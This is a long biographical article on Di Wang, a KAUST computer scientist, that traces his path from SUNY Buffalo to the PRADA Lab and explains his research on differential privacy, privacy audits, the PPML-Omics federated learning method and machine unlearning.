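# Di Wang: from a doctorate at SUNY Buffalo to the PRADA lab at KAUST

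## Education and the appointment at KAUST

Di Wang (王帝) is a computer scientist at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a graduate university on the Red Sea coast of Saudi Arabia. He works on trustworthy machine learning, which aims to make learning systems private, fair, robust and explainable as well as accurate. In October 2026, KAUST listed him in *Profiles* as an assistant professor of computer science and an adjunct professor of statistics. He took up the post in January 2021, after a doctorate at the State University of New York (SUNY) at Buffalo. Many other researchers share his name in Latin letters; his homepage also gives it in Chinese characters.

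### The field and its terms

A machine learning system learns patterns from training data and applies them to new cases. Accuracy is the usual measure of success, but it is a poor one on its own when the decision is whether a patient gets a drug or an applicant gets a loan. Both examples come from Murphy's *CEMSE New Faculty*, an article KAUST published in February 2021 on Wang's arrival. A loan model may predict defaults well and still reveal past customers' finances. It may also go wrong when somebody corrupts its training data, or reject an applicant for reasons the bank cannot state.

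Differential privacy deals with the leak of past customers' data. Deleting the names from a data set does not stop it, because an attacker may hold other information, some of it public, as burlachenkok, in *Fall 2021 Differential Privacy and Efficient DL classes at KAUST*, points out in notes on a course that Wang taught. Differential privacy instead puts a condition on the algorithm that reads the data. The algorithm has to be random, usually because it adds noise to its results. Call it M, and take any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

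Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under this definition, replacing one person's record with another can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits how far the probability can fall too. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, and an observer who sees the output learns very little about any one record. With ε = 1 it is about 2.72. Researchers ask for a δ far below 1/n, because an algorithm that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's whole record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

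Differential privacy limits only the effect of including any one person's record. A differentially private medical study can still show that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer can still use that finding against a smoker who took part, but the smoker would have been no better off staying out of the study.

Accuracy depends heavily on who adds the noise. In the central model, a trusted party holds the raw data and adds noise to what it publishes. In the local model, each person randomises their own data before sending it. Suppose 10,000 people answer a yes-or-no question about an illness. In the local model, each could give the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one otherwise. Someone with the illness is then three times as likely to answer "yes" as someone without it, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. If the true share of ill people is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is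 1/4 + p/2, and the analyst can solve for p. The resulting count is typically off by about 87 people. If a trusted party counted the true answers and added noise at the same ε, the count would typically be off by one or two.

Both governments and researchers use differential privacy. Ding (2024) used the 2020 United States census as the example in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, for a seminar at Binghamton University.

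Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. A hospital might need it if a patient withdraws consent after their scans have been used to train a model. Deleting the scans doesn't change the model, and retraining a large model is expensive. Unlearning tries to remove a person's influence after training, whereas differential privacy limits it in advance. Wang groups the two on his homepage as ways of controlling what data a model memorises.

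Explainability is the effort to show people why a model gave a particular output. An explanation can sound right but be wrong. For example, a bank may tell an applicant that low income decided their application when the model relied on their postcode. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model computed, not only what looks plausible.

### Mathematics, then Buffalo

Wang earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and applied mathematics from Shandong University in Jinan in 2014, and a master's in mathematics from Western University (formally the University of Western Ontario) in London, Ontario, in 2015. KAUST's profiles list the same degrees and years. According to his curriculum vitae of January 2022, Wang received a scholarship to a summer school in algebraic geometry in Shanghai in 2013. At Western, he had a graduate research scholarship and worked as a teaching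 assistant in calculus and matrix algebra. He dates the master's to October 2015, but he had already started as a research assistant in Buffalo that August.

Soon after enrolling in a machine learning course at Buffalo, Murphy writes, Wang found the topic that would become the core of his research, the societal concerns that machine learning raises. Wang gave this account himself some years later to his new employer's writer, and it does not explain why he chose privacy over fairness or robustness. After four semesters as a teaching assistant in the analysis of algorithms, he assisted in Buffalo's introduction to machine learning in spring 2018 and taught the course as its instructor in summer 2019.

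Jinhui Xu supervised Wang throughout his doctorate. Xu works on algorithms and computational geometry, the study of how to solve problems about points, shapes and distances efficiently. He has applied these methods to machine learning, differential privacy and biology, including work on how chromosomes are arranged inside the cell nucleus. On his University at Buffalo page, *Jinhui Xu, PhD, Professor*, he invites applications from doctoral students with a strong mathematical background and welcomes mathematics students, a description that fits Wang well. The university gave Xu its award for graduate mentoring in 2021, the year after Wang finished.

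Xu spent 25 years on the Buffalo faculty and chaired the department before he moved in March 2025 to the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), where he had studied. Wang's own pages name Xu as his adviser. USTC's *Jinhui Xu* page doesn't name Wang, but it supports this by listing KAUST among the universities where Xu's former doctoral students teach. The two kept working together after 2020, and the University at Buffalo lists Xu as leader of its side of a KAUST-funded project on privacy for biomedical data that ran from 2022 to 2025.

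From June to August 2018, Wang was a visiting student at Boston University. His mentor there was Adam Smith, one of the four computer scientists who introduced differential privacy in 2006. Wang also lists a place for the same months in the Harvard University Privacy Tools Project, which builds technical, legal and policy tools for handling personal data. He probably lists both because Boston University's computer science department is a partner in the project. The project's own record, *Di Wang*, lists him as a student researcher for summer 2018.

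Wang also had a connection to the Harvard University Privacy Tools Project through Marco Gaboardi, then at Buffalo, who is listed as a visiting scholar in the project's *Privacy Tools for Sharing Research Data*. In June 2018 Wang gave a talk at Harvard on training models in the non-interactive local model, in which each person sends a single message and the server cannot send follow-up questions based on earlier answers. He later co-wrote a journal article on that problem with Gaboardi, Smith and Xu.

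In spring 2019 he was a visiting graduate student at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, for its programme *Data Privacy: Foundations and Applications*. KAUST's profiles describe this only as a visit to the University of California, Berkeley.

By Wang's account, Buffalo's computer science department gave him its award for best graduate research in 2018, and the engineering school gave him the Dean's Graduate Achievement Award in 2019. According to the University at Buffalo's *Student Achievement*, the dean's award goes to students who have advanced their fields through outstanding research. In 2020 he received the computer science department's award for the best doctoral dissertation.

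KAUST, in *Di Wang*, lists two of the three awards, the research award and the dean's award, but gives no years. Its sentence about them is almost the same as one in the biography for a talk Wang gave in early 2020, when he was still a student, so KAUST very likely took it from him and adds little independent support. Wang himself is the source for the dissertation award and for the years of all three.

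He received his doctorate in August 2020 for a dissertation called *Some Fundamental Machine Learning Problems in the Differential Privacy Model* and stayed on as a research assistant until December.

### The move to KAUST

By then he had a job lined up. Wang lists 21 invited talks between November 2019 and April 2020, at universities and research centres from Alberta to Melbourne, which suggests a doctoral student looking for a faculty post. One of the earliest was *How to Preserve Privacy in Learning?* (Wang, 2019), given on 26 November 2019 at USTC, Xu's old university. He later used the same title for another talk. He spoke at KAUST in March 2020.

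In the abstract of his KAUST talk, *How to Preserve Privacy in Learning?*, Wang argued that most learning models are open to attacks on privacy, and that differential privacy had become the standard defence in theory but people who build learning systems were slow to adopt it. He attributed the delay to difficulties in the data, the privacy models and the learning tasks. He illustrated each with empirical risk minimisation, which trains a model by minimising its average error on the data at hand.

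His example for the data was linear regression in the local model with a very large number of variables, only a few of which matter. His example for the privacy model was the ban on follow-up questions, which can make the amount of data an algorithm needs grow exponentially with the number of variables. His example for the task was non-convex loss functions. A convex loss is shaped like a single bowl, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill ends at the best model. A non-convex loss, like those of neural networks, may have many valleys, and an algorithm can settle in a poor one.

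Wang started at KAUST in January 2021 as an assistant professor and head of a new group, the Privacy-Awareness, Responsibility and Trustworthy (PART) Lab, now called the Provable Responsible AI and Data Analytics (PRADA) Lab. He told Murphy that trustworthy machine learning is closely related to biomedicine and health care, and that he expected his work to have more effect at a collaborative university. In April 2021 he presented the three difficulties to his new colleagues, with an abstract that repeats most of the previous year's. He taught his first course, on differential privacy, in autumn 2021, and taught machine learning the following spring.

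Wang has been affiliated with statistics since the early years of his appointment, under varying titles. His curriculum vitae of January 2022 lists him as an affiliated member of the Statistics Program, and his homepage lists him as an affiliated faculty member. By March 2024, the biography for a KAUST talk, *Differential Privacy for Modern Deep Learning Models* (Wang, 2024), listed him as adjunct professor of statistics, the title KAUST still used in October 2026. His main post is in computer science in all these sources, and his rank there had not changed since 2021.

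According to KAUST, Wang has also held visiting professorships at the University of Helsinki, the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence and Inria, the French national research institute for computer science. The Finnish centre, which the University of Helsinki founded with Aalto University and the research institute VTT, billed him as its visiting professor for a guest lecture on the university's Kumpula campus on 17 August 2022. The lecture, *How To Preserve Privacy In Learning?*, had the same title as his 2020 talk and discussed the same three difficulties. Wang's Chinese homepage lists the posts at Helsinki and the Finnish centre but not the one at Inria. KAUST, the source for the Inria post, gives no dates for it.

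## Research on differential privacy, from the dissertation to privacy audits

In *Some Fundamental Machine Learning Problems in the Differential Privacy Model*, Wang (2020) asks what limits differential privacy puts on machine learning and how to design algorithms that satisfy it. Both questions concern how much accuracy a learner must give up to protect each person in the data. In the acknowledgements, Wang thanks Xu for taking on a mathematics student without enough background in computer science and for encouraging him through two and a half years without a publication.

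The survey of 10,000 people about an illness, with ε = ln 3, shows why the local model is so much less accurate than the central one. Each randomised answer has a variance of 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, so the number of "yes" answers has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 3/16), or about 43. One more ill person raises the expected number of "yes" answers by only 0.5, so the analyst has to multiply by two to estimate the number of ill people, which doubles the standard deviation to about 87.

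A trusted party needs to add noise only once, to the finished count. One person can change that count by at most 1, so noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharp peak with exponential tails on both sides) of scale 1/ε is enough. For ε = ln 3, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ln 3, or about 1.3. This error doesn't depend on how many people answer, while the error in a local survey's count grows with the square root of their number. To estimate the share of ill people as precisely as the trusted party does from 10,000 answers, a local survey would need about 45 million.

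### Faster training with a trusted party

Most of Wang's doctoral work deals with models that have many parameters, rather than the single count. Below, n is the number of people and d is the number of parameters. The bounds omit constant factors and most logarithms, so they describe how an error grows, and numbers calculated from them are only rough estimates.

Researchers had studied private empirical risk minimisation in the central model for about a decade before Wang took it up. They mainly added noise to the finished model, to the function that training minimises, or to each gradient, the vector of slopes that determines which way the algorithm adjusts the parameters. Adding noise to the gradients works for the widest range of problems, but the existing algorithms needed about n² gradient calculations.

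Wang, Ye and Xu (2018), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization Revisited*, cut this to about n log n. For 10,000 records, n² is 100 million and n log n is about 92,000. They presented the work at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in December 2017. Their algorithm computes the average gradient over all n records at a reference model and stores it. It then picks one record at random, computes how much that record's gradient has changed since the reference model, and adds the change to the stored average. This correction makes single-record steps much less erratic than in ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm then adds Gaussian noise and takes a step, and after a number of steps it chooses a new reference model.

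The faster algorithm is just as accurate. The usual measure of accuracy is excess risk, the average loss of the private model minus that of the best possible one. For smooth convex losses, Wang and colleagues bound the excess risk by √d/(nε). This matches a lower bound that Bassily, Smith and Thakurta proved in 2014, so no private algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. With d = 100 parameters, n = 10,000 people and ε = 1, the bound is about 0.001, and doubling the number of people halves it.

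The bounds depend heavily on convexity. For general non-convex losses, the dissertation gives a bound of order d/(ε² log n), from a 2019 paper with Changyou Chen and Xu. Halving that bound requires squaring the number of records, for example from 10,000 to 100 million, so it is of little practical use. The dissertation has better rates for special cases such as robust regression.

### Data with extreme values

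The 2017 algorithm also assumes that no single record can produce a very large gradient. Its privacy guarantee depends on this, because the noise has to hide the largest change that one person can cause. Heavy-tailed data, such as incomes or hospital bills, contain extreme values often enough to break the assumption. A single very large bill can produce a very large gradient, and the usual algorithms may then lose both their privacy guarantee and their accuracy.

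Wang, Hanshen Xiao, Srini Devadas and Xu presented work on this problem at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2020. They measured excess risk on new cases from the same population, which is harder to control than error on the data at hand. Their first method splits the data into blocks, trains a model on each block and combines the models privately. For strongly convex losses, which curve upward by at least a fixed positive amount everywhere, Wang gives its error as d³/(nε⁴). Another method smooths and trims the gradients to limit an extreme record's influence on the average. Its error is d²/(nε²) for strongly convex losses and d^(2/3)/(nε²)^(1/3) for convex losses in general.

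The exponent of ε makes a large difference when privacy is strong. With 10 parameters, a million people and ε = 0.1, the first bound is 10, which is useless, while the trimming bound is 0.01. For general convex losses, the trimming bound is about 0.22, and halving it takes eight times as many people. The four co-authors also tested their methods on ridge and logistic regression, using both synthetic data with heavy-tailed noise and Adult, a standard set of census records. The results suggested that the methods can handle irregular data.

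None of these rates helps when the model has very many parameters. With d = 10,000 and a million people, d²/n is 100. At KAUST, Wang studied this case with Lijie Hu, Shuo Ni and Xiao in *High Dimensional Differentially Private Stochastic Optimization with Heavy-tailed Data*, a paper for the 2022 Symposium on Principles of Database Systems (PODS). According to the *Publications* list on Wang's website, the journal *ACM Transactions on Database Systems* invited the paper to a special issue on the best of PODS 2022.

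### One message per person

Google and Apple both use local differential privacy non-interactively to collect statistics from people's devices, because repeated rounds of messages are slow. Training a model this way is much harder than counting. Ordinary gradient descent needs many rounds. In each one, the server sends out a model, people report noisy gradients, and the server updates the model and repeats the process. If each person can answer only once, the server's questions have to cover in advance every model that training might reach.

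Smith, Thakurta and Upadhyay showed in 2017 how many people this can require. To reach an excess risk of α with a general convex loss, their non-interactive method needs about 2^d · α^−(d+1)/ε² people. For ten parameters (d = 10), α = 0.1 and ε = 1, that is about 100 trillion. They also showed that a natural class of methods cannot, in general, avoid this exponential growth with d.

In the 2018 preprint *Empirical Risk Minimization in Non-interactive Local Differential Privacy*, Wang, Gaboardi and Xu looked for losses that avoid this growth. Their paper on the same problem appeared at NeurIPS later that year. Their method lays a grid over the possible parameter values. Each person computes their own loss at every grid point, adds Laplace noise and sends the results. The server averages the reports at each point and combines the averages into a Bernstein polynomial, a smooth curve or surface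 that is a weighted blend of the grid values. It then finds the polynomial's lowest point. Nobody has to answer a second question, because the polynomial estimates the loss for every model in the range.

This works because a coarse grid can capture the true loss if it is smooth. For infinitely smooth losses, the required number of people grows with 1/α⁴ however many parameters there are, compared with 1/α^(d + 1) in the earlier result. The loss doesn't need to be convex. A refinement cuts each person's message to a single bit with about the same error.

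But the grid still grows exponentially. Eleven values per parameter give 121 grid points for two parameters and 26 billion for ten, and each person has to spread one privacy allowance over all of them. The new bound contains a factor of 4^(d(d+1)). By Wang and colleagues' own comparison, it improves on the older one only when α is below about 1/16^d, which for ten parameters is less than one in a trillion. They also warn that many of their upper bounds are loose. The result answers a theoretical question about where the exponential growth comes from, but it gives no practical way to train a model with ten parameters.

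Adam Smith joined them for the journal version, *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Non-interactive Local Model of Differential Privacy* (Wang, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2020), which added a result for generalised linear losses. These losses, such as the one used in logistic regression, depend on a person's data only through their label and a weighted sum of their features. The weighted sum is a single number, so the problem becomes approximating a function of one variable. They showed that any convex function of one variable whose slope never exceeds 1 is a combination of straight lines and hinges, functions that are flat up to a point and then rise at a constant rate. They smoothed the hinges, approximated their slopes with polynomials and used the polynomials in gradient descent.

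The number of people then grows only linearly with d, but the exponential dependence is now on the error α. The bound contains (C/α³) raised to a power of order 1/α³, where C is a constant. At α = 0.1, 1/α³ is 1,000, so the bound has thousands of digits unless the hidden constants are tiny.

Since the strict setting gave such poor results, Wang relaxed it in the dissertation by letting the server use some public records without labels, such as patients' measurements without their diagnoses. The number of private records needed for generalised linear models then grows only with d²/(α²ε²), provided α is not too small. This chapter, unpublished in 2020, led to a conference paper in 2021 and a journal article in 2023.

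Su, Xu and Wang (2022), in *On PAC Learning Halfspaces in Non-interactive Local Privacy Model*, applied the same relaxation to classification. A halfspace classifier puts a flat boundary through the data and labels each point by the side it falls on. Dagan and Feldman had shown in 2020 that learning one non-interactively takes exponentially many people, even when no point lies close to the boundary. Daniely and Feldman had shown in 2019 that public unlabelled data reduces this number to a polynomial, but it still grew with d¹⁰, where d is the number of features, which is a factor of 10²⁰ for 100 features.

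Su and colleagues made the growth linear in d. One of their two methods divides the private participants into groups and trains a rough classifier on each group's noisy messages. The classifiers then label the public points by majority vote. Some labels will be wrong, but known techniques for noisy labels can still learn an accurate boundary if each label's chance of error is safely below one half. This last stage does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because it uses only outputs that already satisfy it.

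Part of the gain comes from different assumptions. Daniely and Feldman required a gap around the boundary, but Su and colleagues instead require the data to follow a distribution with a certain structure. Their public points must also come from the same population as the private ones, and the method does not protect the people behind the public points. Jinyan Su did part of the work as a research intern at KAUST. *Publications* lists a best paper award at the 2022 Asian Conference on Machine Learning. The proceedings confirm the publication, but their page for the paper does not mention the award, so this claim also rests on Wang's list.

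### Many variables, few that matter

Genetic studies often measure far more variables than they have participants, and researchers hope that only a few of the variables matter. Sparse linear regression works well on such data when privacy is not required. If only one variable matters, the squared error in the estimated parameters can be as low as about (log d)/n, where d is the number of variables and n is the number of participants, so even a million variables add little error.

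Wang and Xu (2019), in *On Sparse Linear Regression in the Local Differential Privacy Model*, proved that the local model removes this advantage. When each person must protect their whole record, the squared error of any non-interactive method is at least of order d log d/(nε²), up to a ceiling of 1. Letting the server question people one after another, and adapt each question to earlier answers, lowers the bound only to d/(nε²). Intuitively, nobody knows beforehand which variable matters, so each person must mask all d of them, and the total noise grows with d.

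With a million genetic variants (d), 100,000 people (n) and ε = 1/2, the non-private rate log d/n is about 0.00014, while the locally private rate d/(nε²) is 40, far above the ceiling. The true parameter vector has length at most 1 in this setting, so an error of order 1 is no better than setting every parameter to zero. The negative result is stronger because the proof uses a case that should be easy, with one relevant variable and every feature equal to +1 or −1 at random.

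For problems with fewer variables than participants, Wang and Xu gave an algorithm that comes close to the interactive bound. It divides the participants into groups and uses one group per round. Each member of the group computes a gradient at the current estimate, randomises it and sends it to the server. The server averages the gradients, uses the average to update the estimate, then keeps the largest few parameters and sets the rest to zero.

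They also avoided the barrier in cases where the features are public and only the label is secret. With s relevant variables, the squared error then falls to s log d/(nε²), a rate they proved optimal. For ten relevant variants in the example above, the error is about 0.006. However, a study that treats genomes as public and only the diagnosis as private leaves unprotected much of what its participants may want kept secret.

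ICML lists Wang and Xu's paper among its 2019 oral presentations, and Wang says the conference chose 140 of 3,424 submissions for long talks.

*Improved Analysis of Sparse Linear Regression in Local Differential Privacy Model* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which Wang and Xu co-wrote with three others, filled gaps in the 2019 work. Zhu and colleagues noted that the earlier lower bounds covered only one relevant variable and had proved difficult to extend. For k relevant variables, they proved a non-interactive lower bound of √(dk log d)/(√n · ε) on the error, whereas the 2019 bound was on the squared error. They also corrected a previous method and obtained an upper bound of k√d/(√n · ε). Both bounds grow with √d, so the negative result of 2019 still holds.

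### From proofs to audits

A proof of privacy applies to an algorithm on paper, but the program that implements it may contain a mistake or run on data that breaks the proof's assumptions. A privacy audit uses the program's behaviour to estimate how much it leaks, then compares the estimate with the claimed guarantee.

In the simplest kind of audit, the tester runs the program many times, sometimes with a chosen record in the data and sometimes with another in its place, and guesses from each output whether the chosen record was there. If δ = 0, the definition of differential privacy limits the rate of correct detections to e^ε times the rate of false alarms. Suppose the tester detects the record in 30% of the runs that contain it and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. The ratio is 6, so ε must be at least ln 6, or about 1.8. If the developer claimed ε = 1, and the tester did enough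 runs to rule out luck, the claim is false. A program that passes the test might still violate the developer's claim, because a better method of guessing might detect the record more reliably.

Repeated runs take a lot of computation when each one trains a large model. An auditor can use less computation by including or leaving out many test records at random, training once, and guessing whether each record was included. Zihang Xiang, Tianhao Wang and Di Wang studied this approach in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission: (Im)possibilities for Audit by One Run*, which *Publications* lists for the USENIX Security Symposium of 2025. Whether each test record was included is one bit of information, and the auditor tries to read these bits from the program's output.

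The three authors and Cheng-Long Wang then turned to the choice of training settings in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, a paper for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. Hyper-parameters are settings the developer chooses, such as the step size. Developers usually try several values and keep the best model, but each trial uses the private data again. By the basic composition rule in Wang's dissertation, the ε values of the trials add up, so 20 trials at ε = 0.5 give ε = 10, and e^10 is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit. Publishing only the best model may leak much less than publishing all 20. A guarantee for the final training run alone, however, doesn't cover what the choice of settings reveals.

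Differential privacy doesn't prevent some harms, even when the proof is correct and the audit is careful. The guarantee applies to one record at a time, so if five relatives contribute records that reveal the same inherited condition, the limit on what an observer can learn about the family weakens from e^ε to e^(5ε). The mathematics also doesn't determine which ε is safe enough for a hospital or a bank. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found in 2019 that differentially private training can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Wang cites their result in the last chapter of his dissertation, where he lists the trade-off between fairness, privacy and accuracy as a problem for future work.

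## The PRADA Lab: name, aims, people and funding

Wang founded his group at KAUST as the PART Lab in January 2021. He later renamed it the PRADA Lab, but KAUST has never fully adopted the new name.

### Two names for one group

Wang still called the lab PART in his January 2022 curriculum vitae. He had switched to PRADA on his Chinese homepage by May 2024, so he changed the name between those dates. Cheng-Long Wang, one of his doctoral students, also gave PRADA as his lab in February 2026.

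In July 2024, KAUST still called the group PART in its profile of Wang. By February 2026, it used both names on one page, with PART in his job title and PRADA in his biography. In August 2026, it used only PART in the profile, and in October it still used that name on the lab's official site.

The new name drops "privacy" and puts "provable" first, although Wang had promised mathematical guarantees from the start.

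### What the group set out to do

Wang told Murphy in 2021 that the group would develop algorithms that are accurate, private, fair, explainable and robust, with mathematical or cryptographic guarantees. He divided the work into theory, practice and systems. The theory covered these guarantees and machine learning on quantum computers. The practical work was to develop algorithms for biomedical, health-care, genetic and social data, and the systems work was to put trustworthy learning into use in health care and other industries.

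Murphy also reports that Wang believes researchers and practitioners are responsible for the informed use and monitoring of machine learning. Murphy's article was the only news item about Wang that KAUST listed in July 2026. Neither the article nor the abstracts of Wang's talks discuss catastrophic risks from AI or how governments should regulate it.

Wang now describes his focus as giving machine learning and generative AI "controllable and editable memorization". He sorts what a model memorises into data, concepts and knowledge. The PRADA Lab gives an example of editing each: forgetting one person's image, removing a learned link between gender and certain professions, and correcting the year a model gives for an event.

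The 2021 aims were properties that a finished algorithm should have, whereas the newer focus is on changing a model after training. Wang moved towards it gradually. His January 2022 CV already listed machine unlearning and interpretable machine learning among his interests, and privacy and explanation are both part of the new scheme. The lab's current list of topics includes neural networks that compute with light, but not quantum computing.

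### Members and where they went

Around September 2024, the PRADA Lab had 19 members besides Wang: one visiting professor, four postdoctoral researchers, nine doctoral students, three doctoral students shared with other institutions and two master's students. Its size in late 2026 is less certain. KAUST's lab site listed only five students that October, and at least two of them had already left.

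Lijie Hu and Zihang Xiang joined as doctoral students in January 2021, the month the lab opened. KAUST's *Events* lists their dissertation defences on consecutive days in July 2025, Xiang's on data privacy and Hu's on explainable AI. Xiaochuan Gou, whom Wang supervised jointly with Xiangliang Zhang, defended a dissertation on traffic forecasting the same week. Hu then became a tenure-track assistant professor at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, and Xiang became a postdoctoral researcher in computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). KAUST scheduled Cheng-Long Wang's defence, on machine unlearning, for March 2026.

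Junxiao Wang, a postdoctoral researcher at the PRADA Lab from February 2023 to February 2025, left for a tenured associate professorship at Guangzhou University. Xiaodong Miao took a similar post at Nanjing Tech University. Liyang Zhu, first author of the 2024 paper on sparse regression, went on to a doctorate at Duke University. The lab and its members reported these moves.

Many members of the PRADA Lab began as remote interns, and the lab tells applicants that an internship greatly improves their chance of admission. Internships last at least four months, and the lab seldom pays interns who have not worked with it before. The lab advertised up to three doctoral places for entry in 2025, one each for data privacy, concepts and knowledge.

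### Continuing collaborators

The number of joint papers in *Publications*, Wang's own list, roughly indicates who works with him most. Conference and journal versions of the same work are counted separately below, and Xu's total includes one paper still under revision.

| Collaborator | Joint papers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Jinhui Xu | 43 (21 since 2021) | Private optimisation and statistics |
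| Lijie Hu | 30 | Privacy, explanation, language models |
| Mengdi Huai | 10 | Learning from pairs of records, explanation, unlearning |
| Tianhao Wang | 4 | Privacy audits, graph data, federated learning |
| Vaneet Aggarwal | 3 | Reinforcement learning, private regression, mobile networks |
| Xin Gao | 2 | Federated learning on medical data |

Almost half of Wang's papers with Xu, who supervised Wang's doctorate, date from after Wang left Buffalo. Meng Ding, a Buffalo doctoral student, co-authored nine of those 21.

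Hu's papers show how the lab's interests changed. Both of her 2022 papers with Wang are on differential privacy, but none of the 14 from 2025 are. The later papers cover subjects such as concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts people can name before making a decision, and knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a language model.

Huai began publishing with Wang in 2018 and visited the lab from October 2021 to April 2022 as a doctoral student at the University of Virginia. Their early papers cover learning from pairs of records, for example to judge how similar two patients are. They later worked on explaining attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weight the words in its input, and on removing data from models trained on graphs.

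Xiang is the first author of all four papers with Tianhao Wang. One of these papers is about protecting individuals in a network, where a person's data also affects what the model learns about their neighbours. Aggarwal, a professor at Purdue University, visited the lab from May 2022 to August 2023. All three joint papers with Aggarwal appeared in 2024.

Gao is last in the table but has been one of Wang's main partners in applying for grants.

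### Funding

Wang's January 2022 CV gives amounts for three grants, all from KAUST. A baseline research grant provides $1.6 million from 2021 to 2026. A $100,000 grant with Gao supported work on private and fair algorithms for health care in 2021–2022. Gao and Xu then joined Wang on a $1.05 million project on biomedical data privacy, from 2022 to 2025. Buffalo's record of Xu's part in the project independently confirms the collaboration but not the amount.

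The lab lists nine more grants and roles without giving amounts. A Google seed grant for 2024–2025 paid for work on privacy in graph neural networks, which learn from networks of linked people or things. KAUST's joint centre with the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) supported projects on learning privately from small data sets and on faithful explanations. Wang is a co-investigator on four other projects, three of them on optical hardware.

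The longest commitment, from 2024 to 2029, is Wang's role as a theme leader in KAUST's Center of Excellence for Generative AI. That title comes from the lab's own list, while Wang's homepage describes him only as a member. KAUST (2024) set up the centre to make Saudi Arabia a leader in generative AI, with applications in health, sustainability and energy. KAUST's *Generative AI* includes trustworthy deployment among the research goals.

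In 2024, Wang said the projects he had led or joined since the lab opened were worth more than 35 million yuan in total, about $4.9 million. The three grants with known amounts add up to $2.75 million.

### PPML-Omics: learning from several hospitals' patients

The work with Gao is an example of the 2021 plan in practice. *PPML-Omics* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for training models on omic data, which are large-scale biological measurements such as the activity of all a patient's genes. The paper appeared in *Science Advances* in January 2024. Its lead author, Juexiao Zhou, was a doctoral student in Gao's group, and Gao and Wang were the corresponding authors.

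Such data can reveal a person's disease, and one hospital rarely has enough patients to train a good model. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Each hospital computes a gradient from its own patients' data and sends only the gradient to a central server, which combines the gradients, updates the model and sends the model back. But an attacker who intercepts a gradient can sometimes reconstruct the data used to compute it.

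PPML-Omics adds two steps before the gradients reach the server. Each hospital first limits the size of its gradient and adds Gaussian noise. The hospitals then swap their noisy gradients at random, so the server can't tell which gradient came from which hospital.

The swap lets each hospital add less noise. If the server knows who sent a gradient, only that hospital's own noise hides its data, but if ten gradients arrive in random order, the other nine also help hide it. In the main experiment, each hospital could use ε = 2.36 per round instead of 1.29 for the same overall guarantee, and a larger ε means less noise. The benefit grows with the number of hospitals.

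The main experiment used data on 13,057 patients from the public Cancer Genome Atlas. The model had to identify which of 37 cancer types a patient had from the activity of 20,531 genes. It was right 73.4% of the time when trained on all the data in one place. Federated learning reached 72.8% without noise and 62.1% with it. PPML-Omics reached 67.7% with the same overall ε, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to noise.

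That overall ε was 20, a very weak guarantee, because e^20 is about 485 million. Zhou and colleagues note that people usually choose an ε of 5 or less. Their formula for dividing the total ε among the training rounds also assumes a total below 1, so it does not by itself prove the guarantee at 20.

The method did better at strong privacy when the model predicted gene activity from tissue images of 23 breast cancer patients. With ε = 0.5, its mean squared error was 1.09, compared with 0.91 for a model trained centrally without privacy protection. With ε = 1, the error was 0.99, while adding noise without the swap gave an error of 1,558, which made the model useless.

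Zhou and colleagues also attacked the cancer classifiers by searching for the pattern of gene activity that a model most strongly associated with each cancer. The attack revealed genes that are unusually active in that cancer when used on the centrally trained model, but not when used on the PPML-Omics model. This is limited evidence that the method protects individuals, because genes typical of a cancer also describe patients whose data the hospitals never used. The attack on the tissue images is more relevant because it tried to recover particular training images from intercepted gradients. It succeeded against training without noise and failed against PPML-Omics, though the team judged the results by eye.

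In KAUST's *Shuffling the deck for privacy* (2024), Zhou explains that earlier methods relied on a third party, which might be dishonest, to do the shuffling. PPML-Omics removes the third party but assumes that the hospitals follow the protocol, because each hospital receives another's noisy gradient directly. The experiments simulated the hospitals on a single machine, so they fall short of the working health-care systems that Wang had described to Murphy.

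KAUST's article also credits PPML-Omics with "perfect privacy protection", which no differentially private method offers. *A Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Method for Heterogeneous Clients* (2025) instead describes it as a way to get the same privacy with less noise, and notes that the trade-off between privacy and accuracy remains. Users also have to choose ε by hand for each problem, which Zhou and colleagues call a major weakness.

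Di Wang has continued to study shuffling in three papers with Shaowei Wang since 2024. One deals with side-channel attacks, which exploit information that a system leaks while it runs.

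## The lab's research on unlearning, editing and explanation

Much of the lab's later research is about changing models after training. One reason, the PRADA Lab notes, is that laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation can require the deletion of personal data. Cheng-Long Wang, one of Di Wang's doctoral students, has done much of the lab's work on unlearning. *Publications* lists his paper with Huai and Di Wang on unlearning in graph data for the 2023 USENIX Security Symposium, and a joint paper on unlearning in federated learning for 2024.

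The lab's work on unlearning, editing and explanation has weaker mathematical support than its research on privacy. Most of Wang's privacy papers prove a guarantee for all data that meet the stated assumptions. In these other areas, the lab has relied mainly on approximations, whose errors it can bound only in part, and on experiments, which cover only the models and data tested.

### Measuring whether a record is gone

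Retraining a model without a record certainly removes the record's influence. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the trained model's parameters to bring it close to the model that retraining would have produced, so it is uncertain how much of any one record's influence remains.

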